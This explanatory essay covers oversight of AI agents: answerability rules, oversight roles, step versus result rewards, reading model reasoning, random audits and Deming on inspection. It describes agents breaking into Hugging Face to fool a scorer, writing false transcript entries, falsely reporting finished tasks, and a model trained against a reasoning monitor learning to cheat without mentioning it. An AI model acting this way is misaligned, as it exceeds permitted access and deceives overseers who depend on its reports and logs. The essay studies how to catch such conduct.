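Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards can reveal problems that no single action shows. In an example from Baum and colleagues, an agent manages a professor's correspondence. There is a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it mostly declines students, because they ask at short notice. The professor cares about supervising them but never wrote that down. After reading the week's record, she can add a rule.

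They distinguish four ways for this arrangement to fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rules leave out something that the principal's role requires | The principal |
| Translation | The system doesn't put the rules into a form the agent can follow | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't keep to the rules when it acts | The provider |
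| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the agent's actions with the rules | The principal, or the provider if its records make inspection impractical |

The break-in looks most like a compliance failure, since many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The advice on 27 June resembles an inspection failure. However, the incident involved an institution as principal and agents that interacted with each other, and Baum and colleagues, who designed the scheme for one person supervising agents, say it would need further work to cover either.

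This approach doesn't require a person to stop every action in time, but it shares several assumptions with final review. The fault has to be visible in the record, and the principal needs the time and knowledge to recognise it and the authority to change the rules. Inspection also comes too late for harm that nobody can undo. The main drawback is the demand on the principal's attention. If she has to read everything the agent did, delegating to it saves her little effort.

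### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues argue that the principal must answer for some harms even if she did nothing wrong. Her role obliges her to guard against certain kinds of harm, which she does by writing and revising the agent's rules. If such a harm happens anyway, the people affected can ask her to account for it. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability because, much like a strict offence in criminal law, it doesn't depend on intention or negligence.

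The professor may have to answer for a harm without deserving blame for it. She could show that declining the meetings was right, or admit that the rules had a gap she couldn't reasonably have known about. She could also show that the harm was outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. Sometimes she can only apologise. She becomes open to blame if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

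The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for something only if they had an opportunity, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against it. Nobody has that opportunity with an unforeseeable harm. Baum and colleagues reply that the principal had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. This reply works well for a leaked manuscript, because anyone who lets an agent send email can foresee leaks in general, but less well for a kind of harm nobody had thought of, since it is unclear what precaution she could have taken.

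On Baum and colleagues' account, the benefits claimant who lost her home through an error that was nobody's fault would still be entitled to an explanation. She would not necessarily get compensation, which they treat as a separate question. The account fills the part of the responsibility gap that concerns explanations. It also allows the principal and the provider to be fully answerable for the same harm, so neither can avoid answering for it by pointing to the other.

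Baum and colleagues consider several objections to their proposal. One is that documented rules and regular inspections can create an illusion of control, where an organisation produces the paperwork but changes nothing. They reply that their conditions make the illusion easier to identify, but don't prevent it. Another is that luck plays a part, because one of two equally careful principals may write rules that turn out to suit the actual cases much better than the other's. They accept this, but argue that a principal still owes an answer, even though luck can affect whether she has a good one.

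They also admit that the arrangement depends on conditions it can't create. The principal needs time, and the people affected need a recognised right to challenge her and the resources to do so. The technology may not be ready either. They cite a study in which deployed agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which would mislead anyone inspecting their reports. They say organisations should delay high-risk uses rather than lower the standard if agents can't reliably follow and record the rules.

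### Who can stop the system

Somebody also has to notice a problem and have the power to act on it. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance types, which helps to separate these jobs. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one faulty report, a designer watches for declining performance across many patients, and a compliance officer uses patients' reports to require retraining.

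OpenAI's on-call staff were doing real-time oversight on 27 June when they saw one troublesome run and judged that it could continue. Someone doing systemic oversight might have compared that run with the message board in May and the growing number of rewarded shortcuts in training. Someone responsible for compliance could have required an explanation of the earlier activity before evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI may have had people in all these roles, but by its own account some information did not reach the people who needed it.

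Gaube and colleagues say organisations need to assign these tasks explicitly. Separate layers take more staff time, and people can lose information at each handover. Every layer still depends on people who are attentive and allowed to intervene.

On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These pauses take time away from research. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and one in 1,000 set off a false alarm, staff would have 20 false alarms to investigate and might start dismissing alarms.

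At the rate Hugging Face recorded, the agents would have taken nearly 150 more actions before the half-hour deadline. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut activity down automatically, which would remove the delay but also the chance for a person to recognise a false alarm first.

### Rewarding the steps or the result

Developers can also place a check much earlier, in training. They can reward a model only for reaching the right answer (result-only feedback) or for each sound step on the way (step-by-step feedback). Suppose the benefits model refuses a claim because of the claimant's postcode, and the claimant also earns too much to qualify. Result-only feedback would reward that refusal and make the model more likely to use postcodes again.

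In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on results with feedback on reasoning steps, using primary-school maths problems. Both methods produced similar shares of right answers, and feedback on results needed less human labelling. But to get sound reasoning, the researchers needed feedback on the steps or an automatic scorer that imitated it. Their best models used faulty reasoning in 3.4 percent of the solutions with right answers, compared with 14.0 percent in the best earlier work.

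Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI studied harder problems in 2023. They trained a scorer on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, then used it to choose the best of many attempted solutions to each problem. It chose a correct solution for 78 percent of the test problems, compared with 72 percent for a scorer trained only on final results.

Despite these findings, step-by-step feedback did not become the standard method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model largely on whether final answers were right. The company reported that developers have trouble defining a step, judging whether it is correct, and preventing the model from exploiting an automatic scorer. Feedback on results alone takes much less work when a program can check the answer, as in maths and coding.

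The Hugging Face incident shows the risk of that saving, because OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for results they reached by going out of bounds. OpenAI now says it is expanding the use of graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when a task is broken. This approach still assumes that the grader can recognise a bad step, and that checking a step is easier than taking it. It also doesn't catch errors in the records. If the file wrongly lists an income of 3,100, the grader will find nothing wrong with the step "the income is above 2,000, so refuse".

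### Reading the model's written reasoning

The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence of why they attacked Hugging Face. It includes plans to fool the scorer and remarks that the attack was unauthorised. OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for such remarks in much of its work, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible given how open the reasoning was, but OpenAI had improved the monitors after studying this incident, so detecting this attack isn't a fair test of how well they would detect another.

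In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95 percent of its cheating on coding tasks, while one that saw only its actions and answers caught 60 percent. When they then trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Using a model's reasoning as evidence conflicts with giving step-by-step feedback on it. If a company penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. METR suggests that the agents may have written so openly because OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning. To keep this evidence, a company has to give up an obvious way of correcting the problems it finds in the reasoning, and grade the model's actions instead.

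A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even if nobody trained the model to hide anything. In a 2025 study, Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. A claimant who asked for the model's written reasons might therefore get a sensible explanation that left out the real reason for the decision.

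OpenAI reported in September 2026 that written reasoning had become less reliable as evidence for GPT-6 Astra. This is a problem for its response to the break-in, which relies on reading that reasoning and applies the strictest monitoring requirement to models of that class. A monitor that worked well on one model may miss more on the next, so OpenAI would need to remeasure the monitor's detection rate for each new model, as the benefits office would with a new caseworker.

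The record of what an agent did may also be unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, METR found false entries that showed an agent running one command when it had run another. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained the false entries. The false entries METR noticed were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations for them were visible, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

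The agents seem to have been targeting the automatic scorer rather than people. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A false entry would still mislead an inspector who read it. Organisations can reduce this risk by keeping logs where agents can't change them, though this requires extra storage and security. A person or another AI system still has to read those logs. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts and described those agents as often unreliable.

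### Checking a random sample

The benefits office can learn a lot by checking a sample of approved claims. Of the 10,000 recommendations each month, the caseworkers approve 9,510, including 150 based on wrong records. Suppose an auditor picks 300 approved claims at random and spends ten minutes checking each against payslips or bank statements. This takes 50 hours and should reveal about five wrong records. The chance of finding none is less than 1 percent.

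The sample has to be random, or at least chosen by a known rule. If the auditor looks only at claims with unusual scores, the mistyped income will probably go unnoticed again, because nothing about it looks unusual. A sample of 300 would include only about 15 self-employed claimants, too few to show that the model often gets their claims wrong. The office would need to sample that group more heavily and allow for this when calculating the overall error rate.

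This kind of audit protects future claimants much better than current ones, because the auditor finds only about six of the 200 errors that got past the caseworkers. Auditing is therefore a poor substitute for review when a single error could be catastrophic. Auditing a random sample of agents in July might have shown OpenAI that many were using a message board, but it would not have stopped the agent that first got into Hugging Face.

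Like caseworkers, auditors need evidence that doesn't come from the system, enough time for each case, and managers who will act on the results. But they don't have to stay alert through 10,000 claims, and they can spend ten minutes on a case where a caseworker has two and a half.

### Deming's case against relying on inspection

Manufacturers had a similar argument long before AI. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised companies in Japan and the United States, told managers in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) to stop depending on mass inspection for quality. By the time an inspector finds a defect, the factory has already paid to make it. Deming thought managers should improve the process to produce fewer defects.

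He also thought inspection put responsibility in the wrong place. He estimated from experience, not measurement, that about 94 percent of problems came from the system, which only management could change. That figure shouldn't be applied to a benefits office, but the caseworkers there can't redesign the claim form, choose the model or decide which records they see, however carefully they read.

Deming did not want to abolish inspection everywhere. He gave a rule for choosing between checking everything and checking nothing. If checking one item costs k₁ and letting a defective one through costs k₂, then checking everything is cheaper when the share of defective items, p, satisfies:

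p > k₁/k₂

The rule assumes that the process is stable and that the check finds the defect. The caseworkers' present check finds none of the wrong records, so it has no value for that purpose. A phone call to each claimant might work. If a ten-minute call costs 5 in staff time and finds every wrong income, and each wrong decision costs 600, the threshold is 5/600, or about 0.8 percent. Wrong records affect 1.5 percent of claims, which is above the threshold. Calling every claimant would cost 50,000 a month and prevent losses of 90,000.

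Suppose the office changes its form so that claimants confirm their income on screen before submitting the form, and the number of wrong records falls from 150 to 30 a month. This change prevents losses of 72,000. Calling everyone would still cost 50,000 but would prevent only another 18,000, so the finance director would cancel the calls.

The welfare adviser might keep the calls. If the 30 remaining errors are all wrong refusals, each of which the adviser counts as a loss of 5,400, the calls prevent losses of 162,000. Deming made an exception for work in which mistakes are unavoidable but intolerable, and one of his examples was paperwork in banks and insurance companies.
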